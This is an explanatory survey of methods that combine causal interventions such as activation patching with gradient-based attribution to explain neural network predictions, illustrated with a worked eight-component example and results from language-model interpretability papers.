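# Combining causal intervention and input attribution to explain neural network predictions

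## What interventions and attributions measure

People who want to explain a neural network's prediction usually ask which parts mattered for it, such as words in a sentence, regions of a picture or units inside the network. A causal intervention changes one part, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves. An attribution method scores every part at once, usually from gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to each part). An intervention measures the effect of its particular change accurately, but each part needs its own run. Attribution takes very little computation per part, but its scores are sometimes badly wrong. Methods that combine the two try to get most of the accuracy of interventions with a small share of the computation.

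### Components and the output score

A component is any part of the input or network that receives a score. It may be an input token (a word or piece of a word), a region of pixels, a neuron, a learned feature, or an attention head (a unit of a language model that moves information between positions in the text). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who score input features and those who score internal parts use the same techniques under different names. The definitions below apply to both input features and internal parts.

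The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat it as a graph whose nodes are components. A node can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one neuron at one token position. Finer divisions quickly require more computation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes.

The output score is the single number to be explained. A language model returns a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, so the researcher has to reduce these to one number. A common choice is the difference between the logits of two answers. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the second "John" in the prompt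 is changed to "Mary", the correct answer becomes "John", and the score should change sign.

### The exact effect of one component

An intervention sets a component to another value and recomputes everything downstream of it. In activation patching, the most common kind for language models, the other value comes from a contrasting input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the recipe for a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

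1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Record how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
4. Repeat for the next component.

The replacement could also be zero or an average over many inputs, and the choice affects the result.

For the formulas, let aᵢ be the activation of component i on the original input, aᵢ′ its activation on the contrasting input, and δᵢ = aᵢ′ − aᵢ the change between them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write F(t) for the output score when every component i receives the shift tᵢδᵢ and the network recomputes its later layers. Here t is a list with one number per component. At tᵢ = 0 component i stays where it was, and at tᵢ = 1 it has moved all the way. F(0) is then the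 score of the untouched run. Write eᵢ for the list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The exact effect of component i is

Δᵢ = F(eᵢ) − F(0).

Many papers write the same quantity as L(x | do(n ← n′)) − L(x), using the "do" operator from the theory of causation. The operator means that the experimenter set node n to the value n′ rather than observing it at that value.

The formula with F adds a shift to a component's value, while the recipe overwrites the value. The two are equivalent when only one component is changed, since aᵢ + δᵢ = aᵢ′, but they may differ when several are changed at once, which matters when comparing results from different papers. Suppose a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7 are both changed. The layer-3 change alters the layer-7 head's value before the layer-7 intervention is applied. Overwriting removes that alteration, while adding a shift keeps it. *Distributed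 Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) calls the replacement "structural" and the added shift "parametric".

### The gradient estimate

The gradient estimate replaces the second run with a derivative:

gᵢ = ∂ᵢF(0).

By the chain rule, this equals the dot product of δᵢ and the gradient of the output score with respect to aᵢ. It is the effect that component i would have if the score kept changing at its initial rate throughout the move. Nanda named this procedure attribution patching when it is applied to internal activations. It takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs to get aᵢ and aᵢ′, and one backward pass to get the gradients for all components. The backward pass works as in training, except that the researcher keeps the derivatives with respect to activations instead of weights.

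The residual, rᵢ = Δᵢ − gᵢ, is the error in the estimate. It is zero if F is linear along the component's own path and otherwise depends on how F curves along that path. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this curvature could not be predicted from the component itself, for instance from the shape of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation.

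The size of the residuals varies a lot in practice. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running sum through which all layers pass information on. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The gradient estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. The estimates are much more accurate for single neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, depending on the task.

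That last figure is an average, so it can hide large errors in a few components. In the same paper's example on the older model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. An explanation that keeps only a handful of components can be wrong about those four even when the average is excellent.

### An example with eight components

Real networks do not come with a formula for F. A made-up function with eight components, small enough to work through by hand, shows the ways in which the scores can fail:

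F(t) = 1.5t₁ + 3t₂² + (4t₃ − 3t₃²) + 2(t₄ + t₅ − t₄t₅) + 0.2t₆ + 3t₇t₈

Since F(0) = 0, each exact effect is simply the value of F with one component at 1 and the others at 0.

| Component | Its term in F | Gradient estimate gᵢ | Exact effect Δᵢ | Residual rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5t₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3t₂² | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4t₃ − 3t₃² | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 2(t₄ + t₅ − t₄t₅) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
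| 5 | 2(t₄ + t₅ − t₄t₅) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2t₆ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7 | 3t₇t₈ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3t₇t₈ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Components 1 and 6 are linear, so the estimate is exact.

Component 2 has the largest exact effect, but its gradient estimate is zero because its derivative, 6t₂, is zero at the start. This happens in real networks for several reasons. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving x from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, but f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero. Kramár and colleagues found that attention weights already close to 0 or 1 cause the same flatness. The choice of output score can also cause it. Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from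 the original, is zero before any patch and never negative. The unpatched run is therefore at a minimum, where every gradient is zero.

The estimate for component 3 errs in the opposite direction, at four times the exact effect. The score initially rises at a rate of 4, but it peaks at 4/3 when t₃ = 2/3 and falls back to 1 by the end of the move. Syed and colleagues traced this kind of curve for the connection with the most extreme estimate in their docstring model, by gradually moving its activation from one value to the other. The curve bent downwards, so the initial slope overestimated the effect.

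Ranking by gradient estimate therefore puts component 3 first and ties component 2 with the components that do nothing on their own. By exact effect, component 2 ranks first and component 3 ranks fifth. The column totals don't reveal this difference, because both are 9.7.

The remaining two pairs are harder to deal with because their residuals are zero, which leaves no error to correct. Moving component 4 or component 5 alone raises the score by 2, and moving both also raises it by 2, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They are substitutes, so adding their individual scores gives 4, twice their combined effect. Components 7 and 8 score 0 each and 3 together. No score that measures one component at a time can distinguish these cases from ordinary ones, because every other component is 0 in F(eᵢ) and the products t₄t₅ and t₇t₈ vanish. Component 4 therefore gets the same score as an independent component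 with an effect of 2, and component 7 gets the same score as one that does nothing.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of such a pair in a language model. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. In a run on random words, restoring only the head's output has no effect, and neither does restoring only the embedding of "Peace", which is the same pattern as components 7 and 8. Backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over its function, are a real case. Their redundancy is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the loss, so the head that failed still showed an effect of about 0.3.

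Whether a pair looks like 4 and 5 or like 7 and 8 also depends on where the experiment starts. If we start with all eight components moved and put one back at a time, putting back component 4 changes nothing and putting back component 7 lowers the score by 3, so each pair now behaves as the other did before. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general version for circuits built from logical gates. Putting corrupted values into a clean run recovers AND gates in full but not OR gates, and putting clean values into a corrupted run does the reverse.

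### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, average the gradient over a whole path where the plain estimate takes it at one point. For an input x and a reference input x′ (a black image, for instance), feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

All features travel together along the straight line from x′ to x, and α is the fraction of the way covered. With F(t) in place of the network, the same idea becomes

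IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(α, α, …, α) dα.

This version runs from the untouched values to the replacements. Travelling the other way only flips the sign.

| Component | Slope when all components are at α | Integrated gradient | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6α | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 − 6α | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2(1 − α) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2(1 − α) | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 3α | 1.5 | 0 |
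| 8 | 3α | 1.5 | 0 |

The integrated gradients add up to 10.7, which matches the result of moving everything, F(1) = 1.5 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 0.2 + 3 = 10.7. The scores always sum to the difference in output between the two ends of the path, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This property is useful for checking an implementation, and neither the gradient estimates nor the exact effects have it.

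Integrated gradients give the right values for components 2 and 3 and now detect components 7 and 8. But they divide the total change among the components, so they are not a better estimate of the exact effect of moving each one alone. Components 1 and 7 both get 1.5, although moving component 1 alone gains 1.5 and moving component 7 alone gains nothing. Component 4 gets 1, although moving it alone gains 2.

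The division of the output change among the features is also partly a matter of convention. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole change of 1 to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each feature's contribution over every order of switching the features on, and gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

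Integrated gradients can give exact effects if each component follows its own path while the others stay at 0. The integral then equals F(eᵢ) − F(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but every component needs separate gradient calls. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang tried this on 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, with four points per path, it took about 73 seconds per layer. On two of their three tasks, measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly was faster.

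The joint path needs a gradient call at each point, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of points at 20 to 300. The eight-component function would need only one call, at the midpoint α = 0.5, because all its slopes are linear in α. Something similar may hold for some real interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that gradients at the midpoint came close to the exact effect at the position where the model's answer is read out, but it treats the adequacy of first-order estimates as an open problem that its test only partly answers.

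For internal components, *SAGE* (2024) describes taking gradients at activations between the clean and corrupted ones to address zero gradients. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the input along a straight line and computes the gradient at each internal component along the way. The internal activations may not follow a straight line when the input does, so a layer's scores may not add up to the total change.

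### The price of each, and ways to combine them

Measuring N effects exactly takes N patched runs, but a single backward pass can estimate all N from gradients. Nanda compared the compute required for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, on a 100-token prompt. Patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which uses about as much compute as two more forward passes, so it needs roughly 30,000 times less compute.

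The gap in measured time is smaller but still wide. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang needed 0.28 to 0.29 seconds to compute the estimates and 53 to 125 seconds to compute the exact effects, about 190 to 430 times as long, with the interventions run in batches. Most explanations cover a behaviour over many prompts, and the exact method has to repeat its interventions for each prompt.

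Researchers have combined interventions and attributions in five main ways:

- Screen with gradients, then measure. The researcher computes gᵢ for every component and patches only those with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues call the second step verification. It would catch the inflated score of component 3, but component 2, with an estimate of zero, would never make the shortlist.
- Correct the scores that nobody measured. Zhang, Zheng and Wang patch a small sample of components and use the residuals they find there to adjust the rest. Zhang and Wang compute the curvature along each suspect component's path. In the example half the curvature is exactly the missing 3 for component 2 and the surplus 3 for component 3. The pairs stay hidden, because their residuals are zero.
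- Merge both signals into one score. Each input feature gets an intervention score and a gradient score, and a formula turns the two into a single number.
- Trace hidden effects back to the input. Interventions pick out the hidden units that change the output, and an attribution method then spreads their effect over the tokens or pixels that feed them.
- Train a selection. Arora and colleagues give every component a score that can be learned. At each training step they draw a number k, intervene softly on the components outside the current top k, and update all scores by gradient descent. Many components move at once in such a step, so the joint effect of a pair like 7 and 8 can at least enter the training signal.

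## Choosing the intervention and the output score

All of these combinations rely on interventions, and the result of an intervention depends on choices the researcher makes beforehand. The main choices are the value that replaces a component's own, the number used as the output score, and the state in which the experiment starts. When the components are input features, the researcher must also decide whether changing one feature should change the others that depend on it.

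### Replacement values

Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the later layers simply add its output to the score. On a prompt where it outputs 6, its effect depends entirely on the replacement:

| Replacement | New value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean over many prompts | 5 | −1 |
| Value resampled from a random prompt | 4 or 6 | −2 or 0, −1 on average |
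| Value from a matched prompt where the neuron outputs 4 | 4 | −2 |

Setting the neuron to zero is easy and needs no other data. But it removes the 4 units that the neuron contributes on every prompt, so a neuron can look important for a behaviour when it mostly supplies a constant. Replacing the output with its mean, 5, keeps the constant and removes only what varies, though the neuron never outputs 5 in this example. A resampled value is always one the neuron produces, but it may not fit the rest of the prompt, and the researcher has to average over several draws. A value from a matched contrasting prompt isolates one difference, such as which name comes second, but misses every component that behaves the same way on both prompts.

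The same options exist for images, where a black patch sets a region to zero and a patch of average colour sets it to the mean. A blur removes detail but keeps the coarse colours, so it only measures how much the detail matters. Masks with sharp borders add edges that may affect the classifier's output. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler list other fillings researchers have tried, including noise, similar regions and content from a generative model.

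Their own method changes a property of the whole image in steps. For instance, an image-editing model gradually lightens a cat's fur while the researcher records the classifier's output. The score is the average size of the change in output per step. For dark-furred cats, the scores were 0.0047 and 0.0031 for two classifiers whose training data linked fur colour to species, and 0.0015 for one trained on the original data. Measuring each step can reveal effects that comparing only the endpoints would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the hypothetical example of an age classifier whose estimate rises as brown hair turns grey, then falls once the hair is white, because some young people bleach their hair. Component 3 in the eight-component example has a similar curve.

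Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared matched prompts with random noise as ways to corrupt a language model's input. They added the noise to the key words' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They then put clean activations back into the corrupted run and measured how much of the correct answer returned. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time (these layers process each token position separately). With noise, GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16. With matched prompts the peak barely stood out, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the clearer results.

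The two methods also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary prompts. Name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean prompts. With noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the name movers, they recovered the whole logit difference with matched prompts (1.04, where 1 is the clean run) but only 0.49 of it with noise. They treat this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study, and recommend matched prompts wherever suitable replacement words exist and the tokens line up.

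The choice of word matters too. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". Each contrast traces only the information that differs between the prompts, so it helps to try more than one.

### The output score

Probability is the easiest score to read, but it compresses differences near 0 and 1. If a model chose between only two answers with a logit difference of d, the probability of the first answer would be 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Three interventions that each raise d by 2 then look very different:

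| Logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.381 | 0.57 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Log-probability solves the problem at the lower end but also flattens once the model is confident.

Probability's lower limit of zero matters most for components that work against the correct answer, such as head 10 of layer 11 in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. But the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's measured effect on probability was −0.022, so they detected it only when they used logit difference instead.

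Logit difference also cancels any effect that raises the logits of both answers equally. For example, a head that favours all names will raise the log-probability of "Mary" but will not change the difference between "Mary" and "John". This is usually what the researcher wants, but it is a drawback when the question is why the model produces a name at all, because the score then misses the relevant head. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference, rescaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run 1. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, but its gradient is zero at the unpatched run, which makes it a poor choice for attribution patching.

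The choice of output score can change where a behaviour appears to be located. With matched factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they used probability, but 1.22 times when they used logit difference.

Log-probability is practical for longer outputs because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the whole text. In a longer output, each word the model writes also becomes an input for the next, so those earlier words can receive attribution too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" explains its meaning. In a test on 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and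 the question 25%. This does not show that the question mattered less to the answer as a whole, since part of its influence may have passed through those earlier words.

Nguyen therefore wants every attribution to be reported with its score, what is held fixed, which output it explains, how the model generates that output and which features can receive credit. It can also matter whether the model's internal choices are held fixed. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When Nguyen let the model choose these subnetworks again at every point of an integrated-gradients path, the sum of the attributions differed widely from the change in output. Fixing the choice substantially reduced the gap.

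### Adding a component or removing it

Call the state with every tᵢ at 0 the reference state and the state with every tᵢ at 1 the full state. The exact effect as defined earlier adds component i to the reference state. Removal starts from the other end:

F(all) − F(all but i).

The researcher chooses which end represents the real input. Someone who starts with a blank image and uncovers regions puts the real image at 1, while the definitions above put the original run at 0.

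| Component | Effect when added | Effect when removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The pair 4 and 5 and the pair 7 and 8 swap roles when the starting state changes, while the other components have the same effect either way. Adding a component measures what it can do without the others, and removing it measures whether the network still depends on it when all the others are present. Removal is therefore more relevant to switching a behaviour off, and adding to rebuilding it from the reference state.

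The averages for the eight components add up to 10.7, and each equals that component's integrated gradient in the earlier table. This works because these components interact only in pairs. For the function t₁t₂t₃, each average would be 0.5 and the three would add up to 1.5, although moving all three inputs from 0 to 1 changes the output by only 1. Measuring both effects doubles the number of patched runs, but any difference between the two effects shows that the component interacts with others.

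Interactions like the one between 7 and 8 seem to be common in real networks. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once with the sum of the layers' separate effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. These figures use noise and probability, and some of the excess could arise because the probability scale is nonlinear. But the joint peak was also typically at least 20% higher than the sum under the other combinations of settings. A result for a window of layers is therefore evidence about the whole window, and only weak evidence about its middle layer.

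### Activations the network never produces

A matched prompt gives natural activations in each of the two runs, but the patched run mixes them, and the network may never produce that mixture itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with two neurons whose natural values fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first value from the point (r, 0) with the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually give a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons.

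They also measured the problem in three existing methods. One shifts activations by the average difference between two classes, another replaces them with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features), and the third swaps learned directions between inputs. With all three, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

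This does not always matter. If we add a change v to the activation h, and Wv = 0 for the next weight matrix W, then W(h + v) = Wh and the next layer receives the same input. In other cases, the intervention may produce the expected output through an unexpected mechanism. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that assigns class A if the sum of the units is above 0 and class B if it is 0. They shifted the B states by the average difference between the classes.

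| State | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, shifted | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, shifted | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states count as A, so the experiment appears to succeed. In case 1, however, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. In case 2, the shifted state uses the same unit as a natural A state.

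Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if the shifted state is moved back to the nearest mixture of natural A states. But this correction removes the ordinary effect in case 2 as well as the artificial one in case 1, so it doesn't reliably distinguish them. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two A states, for which the network computes a sum of 0. The midpoint also shows the weakness of mean replacement, because the network would not put the average A state in class A.

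A hidden change may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the shifted state is classified as A when a context value is below 0.75 and as a third class, C, when it is above. Without the intervention, context values between 0.75 and 1 never produce C. Testing the intervention in a single context would miss this dependence on context.

The proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties, then add a training penalty for the distance between the patched activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the intervention. On an artificial task, training with this penalty alone cut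 the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Alignments with smaller distances also transferred better to classes left out of training.

A hidden route can still be active when the distance is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. Someone who swaps the output of a fixed head has no directions to train, but can still follow two of the paper's other recommendations by reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

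### Changing the model's input or changing the world

Changing input features raises a similar problem. A researcher can double an applicant's income in the input to a loan model while leaving their savings, spending and debts unchanged. For a real applicant, a higher income would probably change some of those.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that attribution requires intervening on the model's input. Their argument concerns Shapley values, which require the model's output when only some features are known. This is usually estimated by averaging the output over the missing features. The average can use the distribution of the missing features given the known ones (a conditional expectation) or their distribution in the whole population (a marginal expectation).

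Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Marginal expectations assign the whole ½ to feature 1. Conditional expectations assign ¼ to each feature because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so feature 2 gets credit even though the model never uses it.

For Janzing and colleagues, the cause of the output is whatever enters the program. Someone can set one input by hand without affecting the others, whatever the relations between the real features. The expected output after setting the features in a group T is then

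E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining features keep their natural relations to each other but lose their relation to T. This is the marginal expectation. The theory behind the popular SHAP software called for the conditional one, but the software approximated it by the marginal one, so in their view it computed the right thing for the wrong reason. They also report smaller errors for marginal expectations on linear models. That result doesn't settle much, since their correct answer for feature j, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), is the marginal answer by definition.

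Their paper was partly a response to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had worked on better estimates of the conditional expectation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas and colleagues object that marginal expectations evaluate the model at points outside the data distribution, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large scores. The same survey describes a compromise by Frye and colleagues, who restrict the filled-in values to realistic combinations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither expectation is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data.

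Janzing and colleagues make the better argument for someone debugging a network, because a feature that the network ignores should get a score of zero. But if an applicant asks what would happen if they earned more, neither the marginal nor the conditional expectation is enough, because correlations do not show which feature changes which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph to answer such questions. Its scores match the marginal ones when two features only share a common cause, since setting one does not change the other, and match the conditional ones when the features influence each other in a cycle.

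### Edge interventions on a causal graph

Setting a whole feature also mixes its own contribution with the influence of its causes. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) intervene on the arrows of the graph instead. An edge intervention fixes the value that one feature sends to another feature or to the model, and leaves the first feature's other arrows unchanged. Their method, DAG-SHAP, averages each arrow's effect over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of these averages over its outgoing arrows.

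In Sun and colleagues' example, X₁ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus another such number, and the output is max(X₁, X₂). They explain the input X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, which gives an output of 2, and count the starting output as 0.

If the researcher sets whole features, setting X₁ first raises the expected output to 1.5, because X₂ then averages 1.5, and setting X₂ next adds 0.5. In the other order, setting X₂ contributes the full 2 and setting X₁ adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, X₁ gets 0.75 and X₂ gets 1.25. With edge interventions, the two arrows out of X₁ together contribute 1.5 in every permitted order, and the arrow from X₂ contributes 0.5. X₁ then ranks first because it receives credit for its contribution to X₂.

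The change in ranking depends on the starting value. Sun and colleagues elsewhere define this value as the average prediction, which is 1 here. With that value, setting whole features gives 0.25 to X₁ and 0.75 to X₂, while edge interventions give 0.5 to each. Edge interventions still move credit from X₂ to X₁, but the two features tie.

Edge scores describe both the model and the causal relationships assumed among the features. A feature that the model never uses can receive credit if it causes one that the model uses. Janzing and colleagues would count that as an error in an explanation of the model, although it may be what an applicant wants to know. A wrong arrow in the assumed causal graph will also produce wrong scores.

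### Computing actual causes

Some explanations need a list of causes and no scores. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a definition from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if

1. the features have the stated values and the model makes the prediction;
2. changing the features changes the prediction, possibly while some other features stay fixed at their actual values (a contingency);
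3. no smaller part of the set would be enough.

In the eight-component example, suppose the prediction is "the score is at least 10" and the starting point is the full state, where the score is 10.7. Component 7 is a cause by itself, since removing it lowers the score to 7.7. Components 4 and 5 are a cause only as a pair, so the definition covers substitutes that would be missed by removing one component at a time.

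Strobel and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank whose network estimates an applicant's risk of default from five yes-or-no features. Causal rules link these features. Background factors can reverse the result of a rule, and they do so twice for the applicant in the example.

| Feature | Rule | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| High income | none | yes |
| High expenses | high income | yes |
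| Negative cashflow | high expenses without high income | yes (reversed) |
| Guarantor | none | no |
| Unsecured exposure | negative cashflow without a guarantor | no (reversed) |

The network returns a risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high. Changing high expenses to "no" lowers the risk to 0.41 without changing the other features, so high expenses are a cause. Changing negative cashflow to "no" switches unsecured exposure to "yes", because the background factor still reverses the rule linking the two, and the applicant stays at high risk. If unsecured exposure is instead held at "no", the risk falls below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore also a cause, with unsecured exposure as the contingency, and there are no other causes.

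The method of Strobel and colleagues tests many contingencies at once, whereas an exhaustive search would try every set of features with every contingency. For a candidate cause, each remaining feature can follow its rule or stay at its actual value, and the search uses intervals that cover all of these choices. It passes the intervals through the rules, written as arithmetic (a AND b becomes ab), and then through the network layer by layer. If the final interval lies wholly on the original side of the threshold, the search discards that group of contingencies. If it lies wholly on the other side, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the search splits the group by the two options for one feature and repeats the calculation for each half.

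For high income, the first interval ran from 0.08 to 1.00, which was too wide to show whether high income is a cause. After splits on cashflow and expenses, all four intervals lay above the threshold, so high income is not a cause. The intervals may be wider than necessary, but they include every possible value, so the search cannot miss a cause. The search starts with the smallest sets and skips any set that contains a known cause.

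On artificial problems with 20 features, the method took a median of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92.0 seconds for the exhaustive search. It finished every run with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit, but no runs with 34. Its worst-case running time still grows like 3ⁿ for n features, so it can't search over thousands of neurons. The guarantees also apply only to yes-or-no features with known causal rules.

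Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme for a check of their benefits. They took the causal rules from the programme's regulations. The median number of causes per household was 23, or 50 when they treated the features as independent. Of the causes found under the independence assumption, 14.9% were spurious according to the rules.

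## Screening with gradients and checking with interventions

Once a researcher has chosen the replacement value and the output score, the most common way to combine gradients and interventions is to draw up a shortlist with gradients and check it with interventions. Kramár and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Run the original input and the contrasting input, and save every component's activation in both runs.
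2. Run one backward pass from the output score of the original run, and multiply each gradient by the change in activation to get gᵢ.
3. Sort the components by the size of gᵢ, ignoring the sign.
4. Patch the components one at a time from the top of the list, and record each exact effect until the budget runs out.
5. Replace the estimates of the patched components with their exact effects, and sort again.

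With several prompt pairs, the researcher also has to decide whether to average the estimates themselves or their absolute values. A component with estimates of +2 and −2 on two pairs has an average of 0, but its average absolute value is 2. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values, so this component stays near the top of the list. The researcher can then use the patched runs to check whether its exact effects also cancel.

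### Three measurements in the eight-component example

With a budget of three, the researcher would measure components 3, 4 and 5, which have the largest gradient estimates.

| Component | Gradient estimate | Measured? | Score after checking | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | no | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
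| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

Component 3 drops from first place to fourth, and the total error falls from 6 to 3. All of the remaining error comes from component 2, which has the largest exact effect. Measuring components 1 and 6 next would change nothing. Components 2, 7 and 8 would then be tied at zero, so the researcher might have to measure all eight components before finding component 2.

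Checking the top-scoring components therefore removes false positives (components that score high but have little effect) but misses false negatives (components that matter but score low). The final list also mixes measurements with estimates, so a reader needs to know which scores the researcher measured. Component 1 now ranks above component 3, but only component 3's score comes from a patched run.

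How much this matters depends on the components. For the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found nearly all of the ten largest effects by checking the neurons with the largest estimates. Making every score accurate was harder. To reduce the total error in a layer of 14,336 neurons to 1%, they needed 32 checks on a subject-verb agreement task, 2,416 on the John-and-Mary task and 5,664 on factual prompts. A small number of checks may therefore be enough to find only the neurons with the largest effects.

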